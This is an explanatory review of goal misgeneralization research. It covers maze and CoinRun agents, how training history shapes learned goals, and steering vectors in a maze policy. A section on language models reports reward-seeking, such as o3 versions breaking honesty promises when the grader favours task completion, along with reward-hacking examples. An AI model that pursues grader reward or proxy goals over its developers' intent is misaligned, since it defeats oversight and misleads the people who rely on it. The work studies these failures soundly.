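### Is this only underspecification?

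Another objection is that this kind of failure was not new. The training levels left the task underspecified, and machine-learning researchers already knew that networks often learn the wrong pattern when this happens. Shah and colleagues themselves list examples from image classification, including a program for diagnosing skin lesions that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph also showed a ruler.

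Both groups largely accept the point. Langosco and colleagues write that the failure is unavoidable in such environments if the training algorithm's biases don't match the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization a strict subset of generalization failures, and give an example that needs no neural network. An assistant learns Alice's flight preferences as weights on cost, number of stops and flying at night. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. But in the bookings the assistant learns from, she always takes the non-stop flight, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well. With these weights, the assistant later books her an expensive night flight.

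The new term distinguishes having the wrong goal from lacking a skill. When a classifier that relies on a ruler gives a wrong answer, it is hard to tell which of the two caused it. A game-playing agent takes hundreds of actions in a row, so an observer can see that it still dodges enemies and finds its way while failing to do what it was trained for.

Missing information doesn't fully explain these failures either. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then switch to apples. The researchers trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters almost always remained, and tested them on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, these agents kept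 collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on the longer episodes.

Unlike in CoinRun, the training data distinguished the goals, because the agents had earned points for eating apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in 25-step episodes that training put little pressure on it to learn the difference. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200 steps.

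In another of their games, the agent's own progress changed its circumstances. The agent earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left, and it learns continuously, with no separate test. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

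The failure doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknowns, each including a question about the value of each unknown before the answer. Given "6 + 2", Gopher still produced a question about the value of 6 before answering. The researchers were less sure that InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences, showed the same failure when it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It may have learned to be informative at the expense of being harmless, but its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. If they would have preferred the harmful answer, the fault lay in the feedback, not in how the model generalized from it.

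CoinRun avoids this kind of doubt because its reward is a single rule that anyone can check. But the researchers chose where to put the coin in the test, just as they chose the length of the episodes in Monster Gridworld. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that examples designed to produce the failure give little evidence of how often it occurs in practice. They suggest studying this more systematically by taking many features that stay fixed during training, varying each one in the test, and counting how often the agent has learned the wrong goal.

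## What decides which goal an agent learns

When several goals earn the same reward in training, the reward cannot determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn whichever goal is easiest to learn. A proxy for the intended goal may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features of the image, or on features that the network and training algorithm pick up readily. It may also be "denser", giving the agent more frequent feedback. They compare this to evolution, which selects for descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

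In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy was a direction or a place, and the intended goal was a small object. Langosco's group also ran a maze experiment where position could not help, so the agent had to choose between two visual features.

### A yellow gem or a red line

The researchers replaced the cheese with a yellow diagonal line in a random place and trained an agent to reach it. They then tested the agent in mazes containing a yellow gem, which matched the original goal's colour, and a red diagonal line, which matched its shape. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted an agent that collects lines, but good generalization if they wanted one that collects yellow things.

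*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that the agent often could not see the red line, because the program draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

By a rough calculation, poor visibility could account for part of the agent's preference but probably not all of it. Suppose an agent has no preference and goes to whichever object it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. If the two objects disappear independently, only the gem is visible in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of levels and only the line in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. It chooses at random in the other 50%, so it would go to the gem in 65% of levels overall.

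For a cleaner test, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built mazes of 5 by 5 squares, drawn large enough for the agent to see the shapes. They used pure colours, and they removed dead ends so that the mouse could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

### Random seeds and colour channels

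They first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

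Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several equally skilled agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, even though they had all been trained the same way.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to the image's separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is red plus green, so on a black background the objects appear as follows:

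| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green colour channel. Training rewards both equally, so which one the agent learns to use is arbitrary. An agent that relies on green cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem, but a green line looks to it exactly like the yellow line from training. An agent that relies on red goes to the gem when the line is green, and sees a red line as it saw the yellow one.

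The red and green lines should then give similar results, but at first they did not. The researchers suspected that the cause was the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines became much more alike. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

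Colour channels only partly explain which goal an agent learns. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright, so an agent that uses only this channel and still prefers the line must be responding to its shape. In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line, visible in only one channel, on a black background. They expected no misgeneralization. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two, which the researchers say they cannot explain.

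They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual behaviour. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were in single-channel colours. Some oddities are bound to appear among so many agents and measurements, but each agent played 1,000 levels of each test, so a strong preference is unlikely to be measurement noise. A researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 98% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one of every 512 agents.

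### Simple goals or early goals

A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a geometric reason to expect agents to learn simple goals. A network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If a goal requires only a few weights to have particular values, the rest can vary freely, so the networks that pursue it fill a larger region of the space. In three dimensions, fixing one weight leaves a plane and fixing two leaves a line, and the post argues that training is more likely to land on the plane. An agent should therefore be more likely to learn "go to the end of the level" than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level".

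A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than the size of these regions. Training can end in a small region if the first updates lead straight to it.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a policy's complexity, measured by the geometry of the regret function around it, governs how much weight a certain probability distribution over policies gives it. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's own. The theory predicts that training moves from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. In a gridworld test, regret fell in sudden steps while complexity rose. If an early, simple policy already earns the full reward, as running right does in CoinRun, training does not push the agent toward a more complex one.

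This explanation is plausible for CoinRun but hard to use for prediction unless we know beforehand which goal is simpler for a given network. It is not obvious whether "yellow" is simpler than "diagonal", and the agents that differed only in their seeds did not all favor the same one.

### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus sign, diamond or ring. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

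They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then took eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel and should behave alike. This gave 12 single-stage and 96 two-stage agents, 108 in total.

For the tests, the researchers added the colour green and two shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any. These agents had only trained with one object in the maze, so their training never required consistent choices between two.

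To test for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, as in chess rankings. If the scores are V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent picks A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

so an object 200 points ahead should win about 76% of the time. An agent that preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross would not fit any set of scores. The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores picked the right favourite in 89.73% of held-out pairs, leaving out near-ties. (This average also covers 190 further agents, most of the researchers' full set of 298, that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.)

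Shape usually affected these preferences more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. However, an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least effect of any feature, probably because the walls were also black.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new feature. For example, after training on a red cross, agents that had first learned to pursue a red object of another shape valued crosses much less than agents trained only on the red cross.

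### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change those ten numbers.

An object is a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape, so a red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The object's value is

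v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that determines how readily the agent learns each feature. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). Simulated training on that object adjusts w to increase

J = P + τ·h(P)

Here h(P) = −P log P − (1−P) log(1−P), which is largest when P is one half, and τ sets how strongly this term keeps the agent from becoming perfectly reliable.

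The chain rule shows where training stops. The slope of J with respect to P is 1 + τ log((1−P)/P), which equals 1 − τv because log(P/(1−P)) = v. The slope of P with respect to v is P(1−P), and the slope of v with respect to w is Sᵀφ. Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τv) · P(1−P) · Sᵀφ

If v starts below 1/τ, training raises it to 1/τ and no further. The fitted τ was 0.698, so v stops at about 1.43, where the agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time.

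Suppose, for example, that all values start at zero, training stops at v = 1.6, and S has no entries linking different features. The object's features then share each increase in v in proportion to their strengths (the squares of their entries in S). Let every shape have strength 3 and every colour strength 1.

Training on a red diamond raises v from 0 to 1.6, adding 1.2 for "diamond" and 0.4 for "red". If the second stage uses a red cross, v starts at 0.4 because the cross is red. Training then adds only another 1.2 to reach 1.6, with 0.9 for "cross" and 0.3 for "red".

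| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The agent in the third row keeps the full value it learned for diamonds because none appear in the second stage. It values red more than either single-stage agent does, and it values crosses less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Blue has zero value, so a choice between a blue diamond and a blue cross depends only on shape. The model gives each object a share proportional to eᵛ and "neither" a share proportional to 1, so the agent chooses the diamond 49% of the time, the cross 36% and neither 15%. It chooses the diamond more often even though its most recent goal was a cross.

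If the second stage had included a diamond as an unrewarded distractor, the simulated training would also have lowered the value of the diamond's features. Displaced coins had a similar effect in CoinRun, where the old proxy stopped earning the full reward.

Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later added to the light. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

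The real table S also has entries linking different features, so training on one can change the value of another. The researchers fitted the entries of S, τ and a starting value, 57 numbers in total, to the observed choices of all 298 agents. The fitted strength of "cross" was about 8.9, compared with 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black.

In pairs where the agent clearly reached one object more often than the other, the fitted model correctly predicted which one about 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 79% when the researchers excluded episodes where the agent reached neither object, which brought in pairs the agent seldom pursued. A model fitted only to agents with one training stage also gave useful predictions for agents with two. Its error, measured as the distance between predicted probabilities and observed choices, was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version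 that ignored the first stage and 0.378 for random guessing.

On average, including the order of the stages improved the model's predictions only slightly, less than the case studies suggest. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153 on the full data, compared with 0.151 for the original. An agent's whole training history still matters a good deal for predicting its preferences.

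### Why colour wins in one maze and shape in another

The yellow-line agents mostly followed colour, while Brown and Young's mostly followed shape. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this.

In the original yellow-line maze, each visible object was only one to four coloured pixels, so it had almost no recognizable shape. Brown and Young drew each object in a 16-by-16-pixel square and gave the agent the image at full size. Small images cannot be the only reason agents preferred the gem to the red line, though, because most agents in the simplified 5-by-5 mazes did so even though they could see the shapes.

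The colours also differ in how many channels they use. Yellow uses two, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in a way that makes a red line invisible to it. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use one, and black uses none. The background affects which channels are informative, as the textured and black mazes showed.

The networks also differed. Langosco's group used the IMPALA network, and Brown and Young used Nature-CNN, which has fewer layers. Brown and Young cite earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape more than colour, but the IMPALA network is also convolutional, so that tendency alone does not explain the difference in results.

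Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed. They argue that their many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages, such as the overall effect of shape, but less convincing for single cases, such as the agent trained on a red diamond, because changing only the seed reversed some preferences in the yellow-line maze.

Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The evidence suggests that what the network can easily detect affects which goal it learns, but it does not show that agents in general favour either colour or shape.

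### What carries over to language models

Reinforcement learning can also leave a language model's goals ambiguous. A program called a grader scores the model's answers during training. The model could learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, and the two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

The second possibility is called reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points is reward-hacking but not reward-seeking, because it has no concept of a reward model. By the same standard, agents trained on CoinRun and the other Procgen games cannot be reward-seekers.

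To separate the two goals, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a language model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. This task serves the same purpose as moving the coin in CoinRun. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

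They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said it rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of what the documents said about the grader had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

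The late version's rate was already near 87% before it trained on any documents, so the documents about rewarded task completion changed little, and most of the difference came from the ones about rewarded honesty. Over 14 coding tests, later versions also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences on details such as quotation marks. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the effect changed comparatively little during training.

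This kind of reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. This was a single course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result.

Brown and Young's finding that earlier training persists has a closer parallel in language models, which normally go through other training before reinforcement learning. What they already do affects what gets reinforced. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for a common training method. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts and its average advantage is Ā, each batch increases its log-weight by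 an amount proportional to π·Ā. With equal advantages, the increase is therefore ten times as large for a behaviour in 10% of attempts as for one in 1%. The report found that the starting frequencies were informative but could change dramatically during reinforcement learning, and that predictions improved when they also used each behaviour's advantage under the reward.

Højmark and colleagues argue that more varied training, the usual remedy for a proxy goal, may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well in every new environment, so adding environments does not penalize it.

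More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and others, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts in each of 100 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 100 attempts, while a strategy that works everywhere can earn it in all 10,000.

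*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate by the end even if it is very rare at the start. The o3 results fit this prediction but do not test it, because the saved versions differ in how long they were trained, not in how varied their training was.

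## Locating and steering the goal inside a maze agent

An agent's training history makes some goals more likely than others, but it does not show how the trained network represents the goal it learned. The most detailed attempt to find out is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a 2023 paper by Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues. They searched one of the maze networks from Langosco's group for the parts that direct the mouse to the cheese.

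The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares of the maze, and by the end the mouse reached it in practically every episode. Unlike the agent whose cheese was always in the corner, this one had to learn something about cheese as well as about the corner, because its last few steps depended on where in the region the cheese was.

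### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In ordinary mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the network steers the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and to the top right corner in others. Occasionally the mouse reaches neither. In one maze that the researchers often use as an example, it settles in a dead end on the right side, well below the corner.

Mini and colleagues first tested whether features of the maze predict the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner. Because Procgen mazes have no loops, the routes to the two usually share a first stretch and then split at what the researchers call the decision square. They ran the network on 10,000 mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability, to predict whether the mouse would reach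 the cheese.

Three distances were enough to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of held-out mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner. It was also less likely to do so when the cheese was far from the decision square, either in steps or in a straight line. The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers left out one distance.

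| Distances in the regression | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (always guess "cheese") | 71.4 |
| All three | 82.4 |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9 |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9 |
| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7 |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, which makes sense because cheese near the corner resembles what the agent met in training. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese adds little accuracy but is the most important for theory. If an agent weighs a discounted reward for cheese against one for the corner, the number of steps to the cheese should affect its choice, but how close the cheese looks on the screen should not. The researchers conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. They had expected this from shard theory, the idea that training produces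 many influences on behaviour ("shards"), each active in certain situations, instead of a single goal.

The evidence for this effect is thin. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, so either can nearly replace the other, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers the regression's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Its coefficient is negative in the regression above but positive in the paper's table for a larger, six-distance regression, although the text says its sign never changed. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, including this one, the coefficient was negative in nine, while the coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13. It is safer to conclude that the network's choice depends on the maze's layout than that it depends on visual closeness itself.

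### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the image is represented as 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid, or 32,768 activations in total. In channel 55, the activations are around 0.6 where the cheese is and mostly slightly negative elsewhere. When the researchers moved the cheese, the positive patch moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels by eye and found 11 that followed the cheese.

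A channel can track the cheese's position without having any effect on the mouse. Mini and colleagues tested for an effect by resampling, or replacing some activations with ones recorded in another maze. Suppose the mouse is in maze A, and maze B has different walls but the cheese in the same place. The researchers run the network on maze B and record the 11 channels. They then run it on maze A, overwrite the same 11 channels with the recording, and let the later layers finish the computation.

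If the later layers use these channels only to locate the cheese, the mouse's choice in maze A should not change when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. If the cheese in maze B is somewhere else, the mouse should behave as though the cheese in maze A had moved there.

Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. This is good causal evidence that the channels influence the mouse largely through the location of the cheese. They must also carry other information, since otherwise the 11% figure should have been close to zero.

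The result was weaker when the researchers instead averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 cheese channels with 11 others chosen at random.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese placed at random |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese channels had a larger effect when the cheese location changed, as the hypothesis predicts. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing them changed the mouse's behaviour more than replacing the other channels. The researchers suspect they had picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. The average may also hide large changes at a few forks, because most squares in a maze are in corridors with one sensible way to go.

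### Moving the target with one number

If the cheese channels guide the mouse, editing them should redirect it. The simplest edit changes one activation out of 32,768. Write h₅₅(i, j) for the activation of channel 55 at row i and column j. At every step, the researchers set

h₅₅(i, j) = 5.5

at the position that corresponds to their chosen target and let the rest of the network run as usual. The value is about nine times what the channel normally shows at the cheese, and they arrived at it by trying different sizes on one maze. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese. In other cases it ignored the target, much as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

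To compare edits, the researchers calculated how probable the direct route to each target was. If the route takes t steps, and π(aₖ | sₖ) is the probability that the network gives to the correct move at step k, the normalized path probability is

P = [π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ)]^(1/t)

Taking the t-th root makes short and long routes comparable. If every correct move has probability 0.9, then P is 0.9 whether the target is 5 or 50 steps away.

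In 13-by-13 mazes with the cheese removed, editing channel 55 alone gave an average P of 0.647 over all possible targets. Editing all 11 channels, by setting one activation in each to 1.0, gave 0.695. If every correct move on a ten-step route had exactly these probabilities, the mouse would walk straight to the target about 1.3% of the time with the first edit and 2.6% with the second. The chance of reaching it eventually is higher, since the mouse can still arrive after hesitating or turning back.

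Editing worked best for target squares near the route the mouse already tended to take. When the researchers edited the seven most effective channels, P was about 0.9 for squares on the route from the start to the top right corner but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it. P was high near the route partly because the mouse tends to go that way even without the edit. The edit still had an effect of its own, since it raised P above the unedited network's value at every distance.

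Real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese circuits they did not find. They are probably right, but the comparison may overstate how much they missed. A single raised number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces, and later layers may respond less well to the edit. Similarly, removing the CoinRun network's buzzsaw feature only partly stopped it from detecting buzzsaws.

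### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

A steering vector changes many activations at once, and the researchers obtained theirs by subtraction instead of by inspecting channels. Let h stand for all 32,768 activations at the same layer. The cheese vector is

v_cheese = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

with the mouse at its starting square in both. At each later step, the researchers replaced h with

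h′ = h + α·v_cheese

where α = −1 subtracts the vector and α = +1 adds it.

At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives, by construction, the activations for a maze without cheese. But the method still worked when the researchers kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved, even though the image and activations had changed since they computed it. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of the move towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse usually went towards the corner instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so an arbitrary disturbance to the network does not explain the effect.

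Adding the cheese vector had almost no effect. This surprised the researchers, who had first thought of the vector as a general motivation to seek cheese. If it were, adding it should strengthen that motivation, just as subtracting it should weaken it. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector removes the signal that there is cheese at a particular place, and that adding it makes no difference because the network already detects the cheese.

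His explanation predicts that a cheese vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The researchers found this in the mazes they examined, where the vector still worked if the cheese positions differed by up to about two squares. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image, though in a few mazes the agent behaved differently under the two changes.

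Alex Turner, who supervised the project, found a second vector by changing the walls. He compared each maze with a version in which an extra corridor led up to the extreme top right corner:

v_corner = h(maze with the corridor) − h(original maze)

(The formula in the main text of the paper has these two terms the other way round, but its appendix and Turner's own account agree on this order.) Adding v_corner attracted the mouse to the top right of the original maze, which has no such corridor. In the maze where the mouse used to settle in a dead end, it now went all the way up. This time subtraction had almost no effect, so the two vectors are mirror images of each other:

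| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Almost none | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | Mouse heads for the corner more strongly | Almost none |

Turner says he does not know why subtracting the top-right vector fails. One possible reason is that the original maze has no corridor to the corner, so the subtraction has no signal to remove. Another is that the next block of layers begins by replacing negative activations with zero, which would hide much of the effect of lowering an activation further. Nobody has tested this, and the negative values can still reach later layers through a connection that skips the block.

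In one maze, adding half the top-right vector had a minor effect, and adding the whole vector had a strong one. Adding five times the vector did not change much more, but at 20 times, the mouse's choices broke down. A top-right vector from one maze often worked in another, but a vector from a very small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a large one. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

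### Does the edit change what the mouse wants or where it thinks the cheese is?

When the team first published these results on a forum, a reader asked why channel 55 counted as part of the agent's motivation. When the cheese moves, the network's information about its location should change, and channel 55 may simply hold that information. Editing it would then mislead the mouse without changing its goal, just as giving a hungry person the wrong address for a restaurant doesn't change their desire to eat.

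The reader also explained why the difference between changing an agent's beliefs and changing its values matters. A mouse with a false belief about where the cheese is will predictably walk to the wrong place. A much more capable agent with a false belief might revise its plans in complicated ways, so controlling it reliably would require changing what it values.

One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for any part of the network that draws the mouse to a location that normally changes with the cheese's position. By that definition, a channel that feeds into this part belongs to it. The team also pointed out that editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channels 55 and 88 had an effect in more of it, so each channel may lead to cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. But the researcher agreed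 that editing beliefs would not be a reliable way to control a more capable system.

The experiments mostly support the view that these channels carry information about the cheese's location. The cheese vector works only when the cheese is in roughly the same place as in the maze used to compute the vector. Subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it does nothing. In the resampling experiment, when the recorded activations came from a maze with cheese far from the corner, the mouse often ignored that cheese even though the channels encoded its location. Something later in the network must therefore determine whether the mouse pursues cheese it has detected.

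*Exploring shard like behavior*, one of two follow-up studies that looked at later layers, found that every layer of a maze-solving network encodes whether cheese is present, but that the cheese affects the agent's behaviour only in some parts of the maze. Nearby cheese had its strongest influence in the later layers. Whether a network represents an object is therefore a poor guide to whether the object will affect what the agent does.

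*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the network that Mini's group had studied. Several channels in this layer correspond to directions. One of them, channel 73, is strongly active when the mouse is about to go right. In mazes with the cheese in the training region, when this channel was strongly active at a decision square, the mouse went right and the cheese lay in that direction in 98% of cases. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went right in 98% of cases, but this led to the cheese in only 33% and to the corner in the other 65%.

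Channel 121 does the same for "up". In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found the cheese 52% of the time with this channel set to zero, compared with 40% before the change. This shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it is weaker evidence about goals. A mouse seldom needs to go up to reach cheese at the bottom of a maze, so weakening any upward tendency would probably help.

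Halfway through the network, the cheese channels still show the correct location of the cheese. By the last convolutional layer, some channels that pointed to the cheese in training point to the corner. The agent's choice between cheese and corner probably forms in the layers between, but none of these studies explains how.

The effect of the top-right vector is also ambiguous. The paper suggests that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. But the vector comes from opening a corridor, so adding it could instead be another change to the mouse's information about the maze, making later layers respond as if a route to the corner existed.

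### Forecasts made before the results

Because results like these can seem obvious afterwards, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers to write down forecasts before the team published anything. He made the request in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, where he also promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. Members of the team had recorded their own predictions during the project.

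Turner predicted a 30% chance that his first idea for a top-right vector would work, and it did. He also predicted an 80% chance that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of the 14 other maze networks, each trained with a different cheese region. It worked on 13, although one of these cases was ambiguous because the agent rarely went for cheese even without the vector. The remaining agent had trained with the cheese always in the same square and never went out of its way for cheese, so there was no cheese-seeking to remove.

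One reader who had already talked to the team about its results expected the mouse to head generally right but turn towards cheese within about five squares. This was close to what happened. They also gave a 65% chance that the team would find one part of the policy pursuing the cheese and another pursuing the corner, which is roughly what the team concluded.

Readers disagreed most about steering. TurnTrout had asked whether the team could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least 75% of mazes. The first reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible even by editing a tenth of the activations. Another reader put the chance at 7%, but was answering a version of the question that did not specify a share of mazes.

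The outcome partly supports both. Editing one activation, about 0.003% of the layer, could redirect the mouse, which is less than the smallest amount on the list, 0.01%. But the redirection was not reliable. One researcher's offhand estimate was that editing the cheese channels sent the mouse to the top left about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. No one appears to have measured the success rate in the form needed to answer the question.

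The successful forecasts deserve some credit, but the conditions were lenient. The researchers judged by eye whether a vector "worked", and Turner mentions that he had tried and failed to find other vectors before the top-right one. The two published vectors are therefore the successes among a larger number of attempts, and they do not show that researchers can find a vector for any behaviour they choose.

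### From mazes to language models

Turner thought the maze results supported the much broader conjecture that adding or subtracting differences in activations could change important properties of large AI models without retraining them. For instance, one might subtract a language model's activations on an unkind reply from those on a kind one, then add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. Turner first gave a 60% probability that this method could quickly change tendencies like niceness in language models. He lowered it to 35% when other maze vectors failed, then raised it to 65% in March 2023 after further results.

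Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, tested the idea with a method called Activation Addition. Mini and Monte MacDiarmid, who had both worked on the maze network, were among the authors. The method replaces the two mazes with two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researchers run the model on each, record the activations h₊ and h₋ at a chosen layer, and add the difference to the activations h for the user's prompt:

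h′ = h + c·(h₊ − h₋)

Here c sets the strength. In one example, the prompt began "I hate you because". The model continued with an insult when unsteered and with a declaration of love when the love vector was added.

In a more systematic test, the researchers added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of its completions contained words related to weddings, compared with about 2% without the vector. The practical gains were smaller, with steering lowering an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3. It also made both models' text somewhat less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

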